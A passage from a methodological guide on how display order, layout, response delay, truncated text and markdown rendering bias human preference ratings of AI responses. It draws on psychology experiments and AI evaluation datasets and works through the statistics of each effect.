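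The choice between counterbalancing and randomization matters much less for rankings. After 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, random order typically puts a model first in 48.4% to 51.6% of its comparisons. With a *d* of 0.13, that imbalance shifts the model's log-odds by about 0.004. The ordinary sampling error is about 0.06, roughly 15 times as large. A site that ranks models from many thousands of votes therefore loses almost nothing by randomizing the order.

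Datasets for training reward models often have one final label per pair, sometimes from a single rater. With one rater, neither counterbalancing nor randomization corrects any individual label. Under the strong bias in the first table, a rater who sees the better response second picks it only 25% of the time. Reversing the order for other pairs only keeps wrong labels across the dataset from accumulating in favor of one model because its responses came first.

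A designer who wants to correct individual labels has to collect at least two judgments per pair, one in each order. If the two disagree, the pair is probably close or position determined the choices, and the designer can record a tie, ask more raters or drop the pair.

### Building a balanced schedule

Counterbalancing and randomization work best together. Richardson, in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who proposed Latin squares for experiments in 1925. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. Fisher argued that researchers should pick their square at random from all those that fit the design.

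In the smallest case, two raters compare responses X and Y. One sees X first, the other sees Y first, and a coin flip decides who gets which order. With four raters, the software can prepare two slots for each order and assign them at random. Without random assignment, the first people to log in might always see X first. If they are also the fastest or most experienced, differences between raters will get mixed up with the effects of order.

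Randomization also protects against habits that depend on the previous question. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) trained 55 people on listening tasks. When people had to choose between two sounds, they favored whichever answer had been correct on earlier trials, but didn't consistently favor one position. Ordinary measures of bias miss this because favoring the first sound on some trials cancels out favoring the second on others. The researchers estimated that at least 13% of the apparent improvement on one such task came from people becoming less biased.

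Raters of AI responses usually don't find out whether they were "correct", except perhaps in practice questions, so this habit may be weaker in them. But a strict schedule could turn any habit of this kind into a bias for one model. Suppose the software alternates model M between left and right, and a rater also tends to alternate sides. If the two patterns line up, M gains on every question, even though M appears on each side, and the rater chooses each side, equally often. In a random sequence, the habit has no connection with M's position, so it acts as noise and shrinks M's lead or deficit.

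Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out schedules for experiments that apply several treatments in a row, so that researchers can estimate each treatment's effect on later results and adjust for it. An annotation project that did this would need to control which pair follows which, as well as the order within each pair. That is hard with thousands of different prompts, and randomizing the sequence of pairs separately for each rater is an easier substitute.

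Data collected on a balanced schedule can also become unbalanced when raters skip tasks or an analyst filters their answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, keeps only the three closest answers for each pair. Suppose five raters judge a pair, and three see X first while two see Y first. If position bias is strong, answers will cluster by order, and the three closest may well be those from the raters who saw X first. The filter would then discard the two answers meant to offset the bias. To guard against this, an analyst can filter within each order or recheck the balance after filtering.

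### Asymmetric transfer

In some experiments, each person works under two conditions, such as noise and quiet. Half the people start with noise and half with quiet, and researchers average the results. Critics of this balanced design have warned for decades that what people carry over from the first condition to the second may depend on which came first. Someone who starts in quiet may find a good method and keep using it in noise, while someone who starts in noise may settle on a poor method and keep using it in quiet. This effect, which psychologists call asymmetric transfer, can make the difference between conditions look larger or smaller than it is, or even reverse it.

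Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that counterbalancing relies on carryover effects being symmetric, so that they cancel out. Researchers often can't verify this symmetry in advance.

The same thing can happen within a single comparison. Suppose X wrongly says bleach is safe on wool, while Y warns against it. A rater who reads Y first will probably notice X's mistake, but one who reads X first may believe it and find Y's warning fussy. If X's log-odds of winning are −1 when raters read Y first and 0 when they read X first, X wins 27% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, for an average of 38%.

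Y still wins, but by less than it would if every rater knew about the mistake. An analyst who fitted the model with a single *d* would find a quality difference of 0.5 in Y's favor and an advantage of 0.5 for coming first. That advantage appears because the raters learned something from one response that they needed to judge the other, not because they prefer whichever response comes first.

In experiments with conditions like noise and quiet, researchers can avoid transfer by putting each person through only one condition. The equivalent here is to have one group rate only X and another rate only Y. This loses the sensitivity to small differences that makes comparisons attractive. It also doesn't solve the bleach problem, because raters sometimes need to see the other response to judge accurately, and those who see only X might never discover the mistake.

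Defenders of these designs also point out that context effects may be part of what a researcher wants to measure. If a product shows users two drafts and lets them pick one, it makes sense to measure how each draft looks beside the other. But neither order matches what users will experience if the product shows a single answer, and it is then less clear what a neutral comparison would be.

A third answer is to calculate how large the asymmetry would have to be to change the conclusion. If model M wins 60% of balanced comparisons and shrinkage is negligible, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the models were equal in quality, coming first would have to raise M's log-odds by 0.81 more than its opponent's, on average over all prompts, to produce that result. This is about six times the whole lean in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For a 52% win rate, a difference of 0.16 would be enough. A small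 average lean doesn't rule out a large asymmetry, because coming first could help one model and hurt the other. Still, it would take an unusual set of raters to produce a 60% win rate this way, though a 52% win rate could easily arise from such an asymmetry.

A test that finds no unequal order effects is weak grounds for pooling the orders. Bradley describes a suitable test, which compares a model with one order effect for all pairs to a model with a separate effect for each pair. With little data, it will often miss a real difference, and margins of error will be too narrow if the analyst then calculates them as though the difference were known to be zero. The test also can't distinguish an advantage that varies between pairs but is the same for both responses in a pair, which is fairly harmless, from one that favors particular responses. It is more honest to report how much asymmetry the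 result could withstand than to rely on a passed test.

### Fitting the order term instead of averaging

An analyst can estimate *d* along with the models' scores instead of relying on the average. In a regression like the one in *VisionArena*, where the coding already shows which model was in the first position, the analyst only has to add an intercept, a constant that applies to every vote. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) describes this as the typical way to include an order effect. The fitted *d* makes the predicted number of wins for the first position equal the actual number.

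If the model is right, this undoes the shrinkage. The analyst would recover the quality difference of 0.4 in the first table even when *d* is 1.5.

The order term is most useful when the orders aren't balanced. For example, raters can look biased toward Response 2 when a stronger model supplies it more often. A regression that includes both the order term and the models' names can separate position bias from model strength, because the same models also appear in the opposite order. Averaging all the votes together can't separate the two, but averaging the votes within each order and then weighting both orders equally can.

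If one competitor always comes first, no analysis can separate *D* from *d*, because they appear only as a sum. *Differences in perceptual latency estimated from judgments of temporal order* reports a mistake of this kind. The researchers asked people whether the second of two time intervals was shorter or longer than the first, and always put the standard interval first. As a result, they could not distinguish a tendency to answer "longer" from a real difference in perceived duration. They acknowledge that randomizing the order would have avoided the problem. A company that always puts its current model on the left and the new candidate on the right would have the same problem.

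A fitted order term can also make results more precise. *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research* (Pollatsek and Well, 1995) warns that researchers who counterbalance their experiments but ignore order in the analysis lose statistical power, so they are less likely to detect real effects. The loss grows with the bias. When the first of two equal responses wins 82% of the time, order accounts for about 40% of the variance in the votes, and an analysis that treats this variance as random noise gives margins of error about 29% wider than necessary. At 53%, the difference is negligible.

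In exchange, the analyst has to assume that *d* is the same for every pair and every rater. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the lean in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was larger on close pairs and people differ in their side biases. If half the raters lean left and half lean right by the same amount, the fitted *d* will be close to zero and the shrinkage will remain. A balanced average, by contrast, keeps the right winner in each pair as long as coming first helps both responses equally, even if the size of that advantage varies from pair to pair.

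A richer model can relax the assumption about raters. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) presents software that can combine an order effect with terms that let individual raters differ in how much they like each item. To capture individual side biases, an analyst would need to add a separate *d* for each rater and have enough votes from that rater in both orders to estimate it.

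Randomizing the order and fitting an order term is a sensible default for a ranking with thousands of votes per model. If someone will use the labels one pair at a time, each pair is worth showing in both orders. In either case, the software must store which response each rater saw first, since an analyst can't reconstruct the order from the texts.

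## Choosing between side-by-side, stacked and one-after-another display

Even when the order of two responses is balanced, the layout affects how easily a rater can go back and forth between them.

In a side-by-side layout, both responses start at the same height, each in a column about half as wide as the screen, so raters can compare the openings without scrolling. A stacked layout gives each response the full width, but the lower one may start below the bottom of the screen, in which case raters have to scroll up and down to compare the two. In a one-after-another display, the first response disappears before the second appears, so raters have to compare the second with their memory of the first.

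In the carpet example, a rater who reads Y's warning about bleach in a side-by-side layout can glance across to see whether X mentions bleach too. In a stacked layout, the rater has to scroll to check. In a one-after-another display, X is no longer on screen, so the rater has to remember what it said about bleach, and may not have paid attention to that because nothing yet suggested it mattered. A button that brings X back greatly reduces this problem if raters use it.

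### An 86% preference for the top completion

The largest order effect in a comparison of AI outputs so far comes from a stacked layout. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that suggests two ways to continue a programmer's code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top suggestion, pressing Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. Programmers usually ignored both and kept typing. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions in three months and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

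Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. That is a lean of 1.8 in log-odds, about 14 times the lean in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The software put the two models in random order, so the lean can't come from better models appearing on top.

The bias toward the top completion could come from the keys, since Tab is easier to press than Shift+Tab and also accepts suggestions in ordinary coding tools. But Chi and colleagues found that users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion, which seems too slow for a reflex, and nine seconds to accept the bottom one.

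But six seconds is also enough time to read the top completion, find it acceptable and never look closely at the other. The timing data fit this explanation fairly well. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, as you'd expect if they were comparing them, but similarity didn't slow down users who chose the top one. Swapping the two shortcuts for half the users would show how much of the preference for the top completion is due to its shortcut key. Until someone does that, the 86% describes this whole setup, including the habits of people busy writing code, and not stacked layouts in general.

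Random order keeps the lean from favoring any model, but by the formula in the previous section, a lean this large still shrinks a small difference in log-odds by about 52%. The measured difference between the best and worst of the ten models was 0.22, so the best would beat the worst in about 55% of votes. If appearing first helped every completion equally with every user, the real difference was closer to 0.46, or a 61% win rate.

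The loss would be greater if the lean toward the top completion came from people who never compare the two. Suppose 72% of votes go to the top completion automatically and the other 28% depend only on quality. The top completion would also get 86% of votes in this case, but the best model would have to win about 70% of the quality-based votes to reach 55% overall. Chi and colleagues recorded which model was on top but did not include an order term in their regression. Including one could have corrected for at least the simpler kind of lean.

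### How memory changes the first response

Psychologists have long studied how people compare something in front of them with something they remember. In a common experiment, people hear two tones, one after the other, and say which was higher. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (Raviv, Lieder and colleagues, 2014) reports two such experiments in which one tone in each pair was always 1,000 Hz.

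In one experiment, 152 people compared a 1,000 Hz tone with a tone that could be higher or lower. They answered correctly 84.4% of the time when the 1,000 Hz tone came first and 76.2% when it came second. In the other experiment, 49 people compared the 1,000 Hz tone with a tone that was always higher, and the pattern reversed. They answered correctly 75.5% of the time when the 1,000 Hz tone came first and 83.9% when it came second. A fixed advantage for either order can't explain both results.

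Raviv and colleagues attribute these order effects to memory. By the time the second tone plays, the memory of the first has drifted toward the tones from earlier trials. In the larger experiment, those earlier tones averaged around 1,000 Hz, so the drift didn't make the comparison harder when the 1,000 Hz tone came first. When the other tone came first, its remembered pitch moved toward 1,000 Hz and became harder to tell apart from the tone that followed. In the smaller experiment, the earlier tones averaged more than 1,000 Hz, so the memory of a 1,000 Hz first tone drifted upward, toward the higher tone that came next. In 80% of test blocks in the smaller experiment and 70% in the larger, a model with this drift fitted better than one with a constant bias toward one answer.

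If memory for the quality of a text behaves in a similar way, we can write

$$\text{first response as remembered} = (1 - w) \times \text{its quality} + w \times \text{average of earlier responses}$$

where *w* is the strength of the pull. Suppose a rater has just worked through a batch of mediocre responses that deserve 5 out of 10 on average. The next pair is X, which deserves 8, and Y, which deserves 7, and *w* is 0.3.

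| Order | First response as remembered | Second response | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 7.1 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Y, then X | 6.4 | 8 | 1.6 |

Here, whichever response comes second has the advantage, because the rater's memory of the first drifts toward the batch's mediocre average. If the earlier responses had averaged 9, that memory would have drifted upward, and coming first would have helped. The order effect could therefore change direction from batch to batch, even with the same screen and raters. If the raters all work through the batch in the same order, they will also share the bias.

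Counterbalancing works well against this kind of bias. Across the two orders, X's average lead is 0.85 whether the earlier responses averaged 5 or 9, because the pull toward them cancels. The lead still shrinks by *w*/2, here 15%.

The cancellation fails if one response is easier to remember than the other. Suppose X and Y both deserve 8 after a batch that averaged 5, but Y's headings help raters remember it, so *w* is 0.1 for Y and still 0.3 for X. X then trails by 0.9 when it comes first and leads by 0.3 when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, X trails by 0.3, although the two are equally good. This is a reason to keep both responses within reach, so that raters can look back at X instead of relying on memory.

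These sums only illustrate how the pull would work. The tones lasted a twentieth of a second and pitch is hard to put into words, whereas a rater can remember an essay as "good, but leaves out the deadline".

### When the preferred option reverses

Layout can also change which features of a response affect a rater's judgment. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review experiments in which people prefer one option when they see both together (joint evaluation) and the other when they see each alone (separate evaluation).

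In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who knew a computer language called KY. Some students saw two candidates and others saw only one, and each said what salary they would pay.

| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Mean salary when seen together | Mean salary when seen alone |
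|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Students who saw both candidates offered $2,000 more to the experienced one, a gap that could be chance on its own. When each student saw only one candidate, offers to the one with better grades were $5,900 higher. The change between the two conditions was far too large to be due to chance.

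The students knew from their own university what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. When Hsee asked them to rate how clear an idea they had of each, on a scale from 1 to 4, the ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. A count of 70 programs is hard to judge alone but looks impressive next to 10. Joint evaluation therefore adds weight mainly to features that are hard to judge alone.

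Hsee tested this explanation with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. People who saw only one player offered $212 for the clearer-sounding one and $256 for the larger one. People who saw both offered more for the clearer-sounding one, $228 against $204. Hsee then told other participants that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. With that information, people offered more for the clearer-sounding player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

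Raters can probably judge the fluency, tone and formatting of an AI response easily without seeing another one. It is harder to tell that a list of seven causes leaves out the two most important ones, unless the other response includes them. Hsee and colleagues mention a similar pattern in teaching, where students rated slick lecturers with little content above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh, who reviewed those findings in 1984, predicted that students who compared the lectures directly would pay more attention to content. By the same reasoning, raters should favor the more complete response when they see two side by side, and the more polished one when they see each alone. The CD player results suggest that instructions with examples of good and bad responses could reduce this difference, because they give raters something to compare a single response with.

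Swapping the sides can't undo this kind of reversal, because the employer still sees 70 programs next to 10 when the experienced candidate moves from left to right. Averaging the two orders gives the difference in quality as it appears in a joint display, and more swaps won't show whether that difference has the opposite sign in separate evaluation.

One-after-another display falls between joint and separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues note that people who see options at different times may remember the earlier one and compare it with the later one. This matters most when raters score each response as it appears, because the first score is then a separate evaluation and the second is partly a joint one.

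Suppose, as a rough approximation, that employers value the first candidate as if alone and the second as if both were present. If they see the experienced candidate first, they offer that candidate $26,800 and the one with better grades $31,200, a difference of $4,400 in favor of better grades. If they see the candidate with better grades first, they offer that candidate $32,700 and the experienced one $33,200, a difference of $500 in favor of experience. The later candidate gets more in both orders, which an analyst would probably take for a recency effect. Averaged over the two orders, the candidate with better grades is ahead by $1,950, halfway between the joint and separate results. This is a form of the asymmetric transfer described earlier, and counterbalancing only averages two different preferences.

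The layout is separate from the type of answer, though the two are easy to confuse. Annotators rated responses individually in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but these were joint evaluations because both responses were in view. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a common way to collect user feedback. These ratings come much closer to separate evaluation, since the user usually sees one response. A company's thumbs data and side-by-side data can therefore favor different models without any disagreement between the two groups of raters.

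### Which layout gives the truer preference

The main argument against relying on side-by-side comparisons is that most people who use an AI model see one response at a time. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their paired completions don't perfectly mirror real coding tools.

Hsee and colleagues make the same argument with loudspeakers. In a shop, a customer can hear that an ugly pair sounds slightly better than a handsome pair, and buys the ugly one. At home, the customer has no other pair to compare it with and no longer notices the better sound, but sees the ugly speakers every day. Similarly, a side-by-side screen may lead raters to reward a slightly richer vocabulary or one extra example that a user would never miss.

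In other cases, however, people make a plain mistake when they see only one option. When people in Hsee's (1998) experiments each saw only one option, they valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in a cup that looked half-empty. They also judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favorably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together. It is hard to argue that the separate judgments reflected people's preferences better, since they favored less ice cream and fewer usable dishes.

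Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that the experiments don't settle whether either kind of evaluation is reliable. They show that the two methods disagree, but not which one to trust.

The best display for comparing AI responses depends largely on whether their differences have consequences after the user finishes reading. A user who trusts X's advice about bleach ends up with a ruined carpet. A joint display is better for catching such errors and omissions, even though users will see only one response. The loudspeaker argument is stronger for tone, length and style, where the experience of reading is most of what matters. Hsee and colleagues similarly limit their argument to decisions whose main purpose is a good experience.

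Hsee's participants judged short descriptions of products and people, so the size of these effects for long AI responses is uncertain. To measure it, a researcher could randomly assign raters to see the same pairs of responses side by side, one after the other, or with only one response shown. An 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two layouts requires about 1,570 independent choices per layout. The overall win rate could hide a reversal if one layout favors polish in some pairs and completeness in others, and these effects cancel out. The researcher would do better to choose pairs in advance in which one response is more polished and the other more complete.

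### When one response arrives later

On a live site, the models write their responses while the rater waits, and one usually finishes before the other. Swapping the sides on which the responses appear doesn't remove this delay, because the slower response arrives late on either side.

Delay can also turn an ordinary order effect into a bias for one model. Suppose raters start with whichever response is ready first, and that being read first raises a response's log-odds of being preferred by 0.13. If model M is ready first in 80% of comparisons, it gains about 0.08 in log-odds on average, or two percentage points in an even match. M keeps this advantage even if it appears on the left exactly half the time.

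Waiting may also affect raters' opinions directly. Lambert notes that since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, people can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that tries to adjust for this. Scale AI, a company that sells labeled data, runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two responses side by side, one from the model they were already talking to and one from another model. Both appear on the screen as the models write them. The analysts add the difference in loading time to the Bradley-Terry model:

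$$\text{log-odds that left wins} = s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}} + \gamma\,(t_{\text{left}} - t_{\text{right}}) + \text{other terms}$$

*t* is the time a response takes to load, and *γ* is the effect of loading time. The other terms cover length, formatting, a constant, and which model the user was already talking to. If *γ* were 0.02 per second, a model that always took ten seconds longer than its opponent would get an extra 0.2 in log-odds, enough to win 55% of comparisons between equal responses. The adjustment would subtract that 0.2.

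The estimated *γ* was positive, so users preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI reports the direction of the coefficient but not its size, though the changes in rank give some idea of its importance. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th, and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 3rd. These moves may reflect fairly small changes in score, because a model's rank depends on how many others are clearly ahead of it.

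Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously read a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that the pattern could have another cause. Each model already has its own score, so *γ* mostly reflects how preferences change when the gap in loading time between the same two models varies from prompt to prompt. A slow model may take even longer on hard prompts, and those may be the prompts where its extra work improves the answer. Adjusting for loading time would then remove some real quality along with any bias.

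In the code editor study, Chi and colleagues held back both completions until the slower one was ready, so users couldn't tell which model had caused the delay. When the researchers added each model's delay to their regression, slower completions still did worse, with a coefficient of −0.17 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.00) on a standardized scale. Users never saw the difference in speed, so unless that result is chance, it must come from something correlated with slowness.

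Scale AI's November 2025 follow-up post, *SEAL Showdown*, gives another reason to doubt that users simply reward waiting. The company tested GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort normally means a longer wait, but the three versions ranked 14th, 19th and 21st with the style adjustments and 18th, 18th and 20th without them. Users may have disliked something about the high-effort answers enough to outweigh any benefit from the delay.

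Removing the delay from the screen is safer than estimating its effect afterwards. Projects that collect training labels can generate all the responses in advance and show both at once. A live site can hold back the faster response, as the code editor did, but then every user waits for the slower model. Chi and colleagues found that users were less likely to accept either completion as the wait grew, so the researchers changed how often they paired each model with the others, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. A company that also wants to evaluate speed can time the responses separately and have raters judge only the text.

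## Showing long responses: cut-off text, collapsed text and scrolling

Even when two responses appear at the same time, one or both may be too long for the space on the screen. A rater may then miss the end of a response for one of four reasons.

First, the response may be cut off because the model reached its length limit mid-sentence. The stored text stops there too, so a rater who marks the response down as unfinished has judged it correctly. But if the researchers set a lower limit than ordinary users would have, the label reflects the limit more than the model.

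In the other three cases, the full response exists but the rater may not see all of it, because the interface hides the end, collapses it behind a "show more" button, or puts the text in a panel that the rater has to scroll.

| Case | Who can read the end | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped early | Nobody, because there is no more text | The stored text |
| The interface hides the end | Nobody | Only the opening |
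| A button reveals the end | Raters who click it | The opening or the whole, depending on the rater |
| The rater has to scroll | Raters who scroll far enough | Anything from the opening to the whole |

In the first two cases, every rater sees the same text, unless the amount visible depends on screen size. In the last two, what raters see depends on whether they click or scroll. But everyone starts from the same view, so all the raters who do neither miss the same text.

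### A mistake at word 700

Suppose two models each write a 900-word guide to cleaning wool carpets, guide X and guide Y, and the interface shows only the first 400 words of each. Guide X wrongly recommends bleach at word 700. Guide Y has no mistakes, but its opening is duller, so 70% of raters prefer X.

Adding more raters will not reveal the mistake. A majority of nine picks X 90% of the time, and a larger group would pick it even more often. All the raters may agree, and the reasons they give may be accurate about the text they saw. Swapping the positions of X and Y changes nothing, because the mention of bleach is hidden on either side. Cutting both responses after the same number of words still favors the one whose faults come late.

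If the designer adds a button that reveals the rest, and each rater has a 30% chance of clicking it, then on average 2.7 of nine raters see the mistake. The chance that five or more see it is only 10%, so the result depends heavily on the raters who read only the openings. The table assumes that everyone who sees the bleach advice chooses Y.

| Opening-only raters who prefer X | Expected share of votes for Y | Chance that a majority of nine picks Y |
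|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 83% |
| 70% | 51% | 52% |
| 80% | 44% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

The button helps a lot when the openings are about equally good. But if more than about 71% of the raters who read only the openings prefer X, the majority vote is usually wrong.

Yet at least one of the nine raters sees the mistake 96% of the time. Even with three raters, the chance is 66%. A designer could use this by adding a checkbox for serious errors and having a second person check whatever raters flag. A majority vote loses this information unless enough raters see the mistake. A filter for consistent answers, like the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, could even delete it. If one or two of five raters had found a hidden mistake, the filter would probably have removed their answers.

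### How annotation projects show long text

Scrolling panels are a common way to show long responses. *Too Good to Be Real?* used them and randomized which side each response appeared on. Across 400 pairs, the annotators agreed fairly well about which answer they preferred, with an average kappa of 0.67 to 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The paper doesn't report how far they scrolled, so many of them may still have missed the same endings.

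Other projects rely on raters to open the text. *PRD* (2023) collected human comparisons through a form with a button that hides or shows the responses. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which experts on Islamic ethics wrote and compared responses. The instructions warn raters that the spreadsheet view may cut responses off and tell them to expand the cells. Only raters who do so will read the end of a response that has been cut off.

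An earlier stage of the same project used a web page that showed responses from three models side by side. Sencar and colleagues considered including more models, but the additional responses were often long and put too much strain on the experts. Showing all the text doesn't help much if there is more than raters can take in.

### How far raters read

There seem to be few direct experiments on cut-off text in preference labeling, so we can only infer the size of the effect, mostly from studies that track how people read.

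The most detailed of these is *Tracing How Annotators Think*, by de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025). They blurred all the text on the screen, so people had to move the mouse over it to read it. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, so that three people would judge each of the 1,000 pairs.

People rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, but skipped more and more toward the end. On average, they skipped 15.6 words (about 11% of the average length) of the response they chose and 21.7 words (about 17%) of the one they rejected.

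These responses averaged only about 140 words, and the researchers left out the longest 10% of items. Raters would probably skip a larger share of a 900-word response. On the other hand, some people in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed their reading, which may have led them to skip text they would otherwise have read.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the weaker response early and stop reading it. But people returned to the response they chose more often than to the one they rejected (38% of cases versus 25%), which gave them more chances to read words they had missed.

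If raters do stop reading the response they like less, they may miss late strengths more often than late mistakes. In the carpet example, X has the livelier opening, so raters would be more likely to reach its advice about bleach than the best part of Y. The labels would then be biased toward responses with good openings, even though both responses were available in full.

The usual checks would not have exposed the skipping. Raters in this study showed no bias toward either position, and those who agreed with each other read about as much as those who disagreed, with the mouse resting on 58% and 57% of the words respectively. (A word counts only if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, so even careful readers score well below 100%.) De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm annotation quality. However, if most raters skipped the endings, their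 agreement can't show that the endings didn't matter.

Eye tracking shows a similar pattern. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, people chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked their own questions, so they had some reason to care about the answers. Even so, they focused mostly on the early part of long responses, and some barely read the response. The further they read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. The researchers explain this by saying that people tend to finish what they like, though reading further may also have given them more reasons to like it. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people and also found that they read preferred and non-preferred responses differently.

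People in the first of these eye-tracking studies also moved through the left response faster than the right one. If raters read one side less thoroughly, they are more likely to miss a mistake near the end of that response. Swapping the sides gives both models' mistakes the same chance of being missed, but if 60% of raters would catch a mistake on one side and 40% on the other, half would still miss it on average.

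### Getting raters to the end

A designer can record how much each rater looked at and discard answers from those who saw too little. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* set minimums for how much of the recorded gaze fell on the responses and for the share of characters each person viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum. The study also checked the summaries that workers wrote of their conversations, then removed 24 people and 9.4% of the tasks. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so a low score doesn't prove that someone failed to read.

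Most projects can't film their raters, but a log of scroll position should give a rough idea of how far they got. With medium and long responses, mouse position followed gaze closely because people had to move the mouse to the text box to scroll. The log can show that a rater never reached word 700, but not that a rater who did reach it read anything on the way, because someone who knows that the answer buttons unlock at the bottom of the panel can scroll there in a second.

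De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response. Correct answers are harder to fake than scrolling, but the questions take time to write and might draw raters' attention to details that would not otherwise have affected their choice. A project could limit both problems by asking them for only a small random sample of pairs, without telling raters in advance which ones.

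Leaving out long pairs is easier, and it makes sense in a study of reading behavior. But labels collected this way for a reward model or a ranking provide little evidence of how good long responses are.

### When cutting hides a preference for length

People often prefer the longer of two responses. This preference is separate from whether they read to the end, but cutting off the text can hide or even reverse it.

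In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), experienced annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, including time to check facts and write reasons, so they probably read most responses to the end.

Averaged over languages and criteria, they preferred the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, after an adjustment for ties. The figure was 67.8% for overall quality and 51.0% for safety, but nearly 95% of the safety judgments were ties, which left little room for any preference to show. The figure also varied widely by language, from 52.7% in Norwegian and 53.9% in English to 77.0% in Hindi.

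Mikhailov and colleagues warn that length and content vary together, so these figures don't isolate a preference for length itself. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 298 words, while the other four models' averages ranged from 120 to 207. Annotators who thought GPT-4o-mini gave the best answers would therefore have appeared to prefer longer ones. In English, the older GPT-4 wrote the shortest responses on average, and the preference for longer responses was much weaker.

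Suppose a panel shows only the first 400 words of each response, and one response has 900 words while the other has 400. If nothing indicates that text is missing, the two look equally long, so raters can't favor the longer one for its length or credit it for anything useful in its last 500 words.

The preference could even reverse, because the shorter response reaches its conclusion while the longer one breaks off. If raters would choose the longer response 60.2% of the time after seeing all of it, its advantage is 0.41 in log-odds. If the cut reduces that by 0.5, a made-up figure, they choose it only 48% of the time. An analyst who didn't know about the cut might conclude that these raters prefer shorter responses.

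A scroll bar or a "show more" button may have the opposite effect. It lets raters see that a response is long without reading it, and some may take length as a sign of thoroughness. If so, they give the longer response credit for text they haven't read, including the bleach advice at word 700.

The stored text is therefore sometimes longer than the text the rater saw before voting, so an analyst who wants to adjust for length has to know how much of each response was visible.

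## Rendering markdown and code, and adjusting for style afterwards

A response may look quite different on screen from the stored text, even when the rater sees every word. Most language models write in markdown, and an interface can either render the symbols as headings, bold type and lists or leave them as they are.

### One response, raw and rendered

In raw markdown, response Y to the question about wine on a wool carpet might look like this:

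    ### Red wine on wool

    1. **Blot** the stain with a dry cloth. Don't rub.
    2. Dab on **cold water** and blot again.
    3. Repeat until the cloth comes away clean.

    **Warning:** never use bleach on wool.

Rendered, it looks like this, usually with the first line in larger type:

> **Red wine on wool**
>
> 1. **Blot** the stain with a dry cloth. Don't rub.
> 2. Dab on **cold water** and blot again.
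> 3. Repeat until the cloth comes away clean.
>
> **Warning:** never use bleach on wool.

The words are the same, but the warning stands out more in the second version. In the first, the reader has to look past 15 hash signs and asterisks. That is a minor nuisance here, but a raw table or equation can be almost unreadable.

Rendering markdown changes only how response Y looks, because response X is a plain paragraph. Suppose the two are equally good, rendered formatting adds 0.2 to Y's log-odds of being chosen, and visible symbols subtract 0.1. Y then wins 55% of the time on a screen that renders markdown and 47.5% on one that doesn't, whichever side it is on.

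Models differ in how much markdown they use, so the effect doesn't cancel out between them. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored nine models on their use of it. GPT-4o rewrote each response with full markdown formatting while keeping the content, and the score reflects how many structural changes this took, with 1 meaning none. DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.946, GPT-4o 0.865, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.569 and Baichuan2-13B 0.171. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.710, higher than the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An interface that shows raw text could therefore most disadvantage the models that use the most markdown.

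Partial rendering can also favor some models. Chen and colleagues show a case where GPT-4o-mini wrote equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them as plain text. If an interface renders bold type but not LaTeX, raters see GPT-4o-mini's equations as strings of backslashes and brackets.

### How much rendering matters to people

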